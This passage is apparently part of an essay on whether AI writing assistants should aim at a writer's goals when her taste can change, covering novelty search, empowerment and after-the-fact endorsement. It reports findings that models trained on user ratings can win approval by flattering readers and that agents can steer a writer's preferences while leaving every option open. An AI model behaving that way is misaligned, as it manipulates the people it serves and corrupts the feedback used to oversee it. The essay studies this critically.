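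The maze experiments don't remove the need for a goal either, because the researchers needed the maze's exit to judge that novelty search did better. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more broadly that the more ambitious an objective is, the less it guides the search, and points out that art, technology and mathematics have developed without a single fixed goal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether choosing an objective in advance has hidden drawbacks. They cite Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by picking the ones they like. But these users select by taste, as do the audiences of an artistic tradition. This supports using novelty to find candidates for the writer, who would then have to choose between them by some other standard.

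### Keeping options open

An agent could also avoid guessing the person's goal by protecting her ability to pursue whatever goal she adopts. Researchers measure this ability by empowerment, which Canaan and colleagues describe as a person's potential influence over the world she can perceive. Formally, it is the most information that her choice of action could carry about the outcome. If she can reliably bring about any of N different outcomes, this comes to:

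empowerment = log₂ N bits

A draft that could still lead to eight different endings has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If the agent adds a scene that leaves only two endings possible, empowerment falls to 1 bit. An agent that maximized empowerment would leave out that scene or find one that kept more endings available. It wouldn't need to know which ending the writer would choose, so a change in her taste wouldn't change how it ranked its options.

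Empowerment can rank moves in the middle of a work by how much they leave open, but it can't rank finished works. Once the writer has committed to either the tragedy or the comedy, only one outcome remains, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 in both cases. A blank page scores higher than an excellent story that needs only its last line. Eight dull endings also score higher than two brilliant ones, and the score depends on whether two endings that differ by a comma count as separate outcomes.

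A more serious problem is that after the agent has steered the writer towards comedy, she could still type a tragedy but just doesn't want to. If "reachable" means anything she is able to write, steering doesn't reduce her empowerment, and an agent could change her taste completely while keeping every option available. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed similarly felt in control because they could always reject or edit a suggestion. We could instead count only the stories she might realistically choose, but the agent would then need a model of her preferences, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

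### Asking her afterwards

The most natural test may be whether the writer, after finishing the work, is glad it turned out as it did. The songwriter kept the minor chord, and few people would say the agent wronged her by playing it. This test can rank finished works, and it accounts for what the writer learned by making them. It corresponds to letting her final self judge every story.

For the same reason, an agent can do well on this test by changing the person who judges it. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of language models to this test, because people rate a response after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering the reader or sounding authoritative. The writer who came to love comedy endorses what happened, whichever of the two stories about her is true.

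Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, show how much a person's approval of a text can fail to capture. They asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writers edited it if needed to reflect their opinion. They changed the AI's text only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

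Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written judged the writers' opinions to be more extreme when AI had helped, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the writers had said they didn't want AI to have this effect. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions didn't change how often people edited the text or how often they preferred it.

The writers may still have chosen well, since the AI's paragraphs also seemed clearer and much more informative, and someone could reasonably accept a stronger tone in exchange. But a writer can approve a whole paragraph without approving each change in it. Similarly, Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of the chatbot felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet reported about the same satisfaction as people who had written alone. When Röttger and colleagues used a trained model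 to select text that distorted people's views less, people accepted the AI's text less often. Training an agent purely on acceptance would therefore reward it for keeping the distortion.

Designers could make a writer's endorsement more informative by waiting a few months before asking for it, explaining how the agent had influenced the work, and showing her a version made without it. Without that version, her approval of the comedy wouldn't show how she would value the tragedy she didn't write. Even then, she would be comparing the two stories after the agent had steered her.

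### A preference that stays put

People may be less changeable than all this suggests. A writer can lose interest in tragedy and still want, as she always has, to be surprised by where a story goes. This is a higher-order preference, one about how her more particular preferences should develop. If it stays the same throughout the work, an agent can aim at it, and a best joint action may exist after all.

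In the small example, suppose both selves care most about being surprised and agree that only the comedy would surprise her. Both then rank comedy first, so the case is no longer ambiguous by Carroll and colleagues' definition, and the best policy is to steer. Their closest equivalent to this shared standard is a "privileged" reward, a single standard that someone has chosen as correct for judging everything that happens.

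The argument is right that a change of taste doesn't by itself rule out an optimum, but it is hard to find a preference that is both stable and precise enough to rank the options. A wish to be surprised is too imprecise, because random letters would satisfy it. If the writer wants a surprise that is also good, the agent still needs to know whether to judge by her taste before or after it changes, which is the original problem. Higher-order preferences can also conflict. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the opinion experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the "seed" of the idea is his. A writer could want this assurance and also want to be surprised, but the two preferences would favour different agents.

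Researchers could test the idea by asking writers, several weeks before they begin, what they want from the process. They would then randomly assign each writer to work alone, with an agent that favoured comedy, or with one that favoured tragedy, and repeat the questions afterwards and again some months later. The second experiment that Dolan describes measured opinions weeks in advance, so the design is practical. The results would support the higher-order view if the writers' taste in stories shifted toward the genre their agent favoured while their broader aims stayed the same.

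Even if the aims were stable, the researchers would also have to show all the groups the same pairs of stories and ask which story in each pair better satisfied the aims the writers had stated at the start. If writers with similar aims agreed regardless of which agent they had worked with, those aims could define an optimum. If the comedy group chose the comedies and the tragedy group chose the tragedies, each convinced that its own stories had the right kind of surprise, the aim would be stable but too vague to guide the agent.
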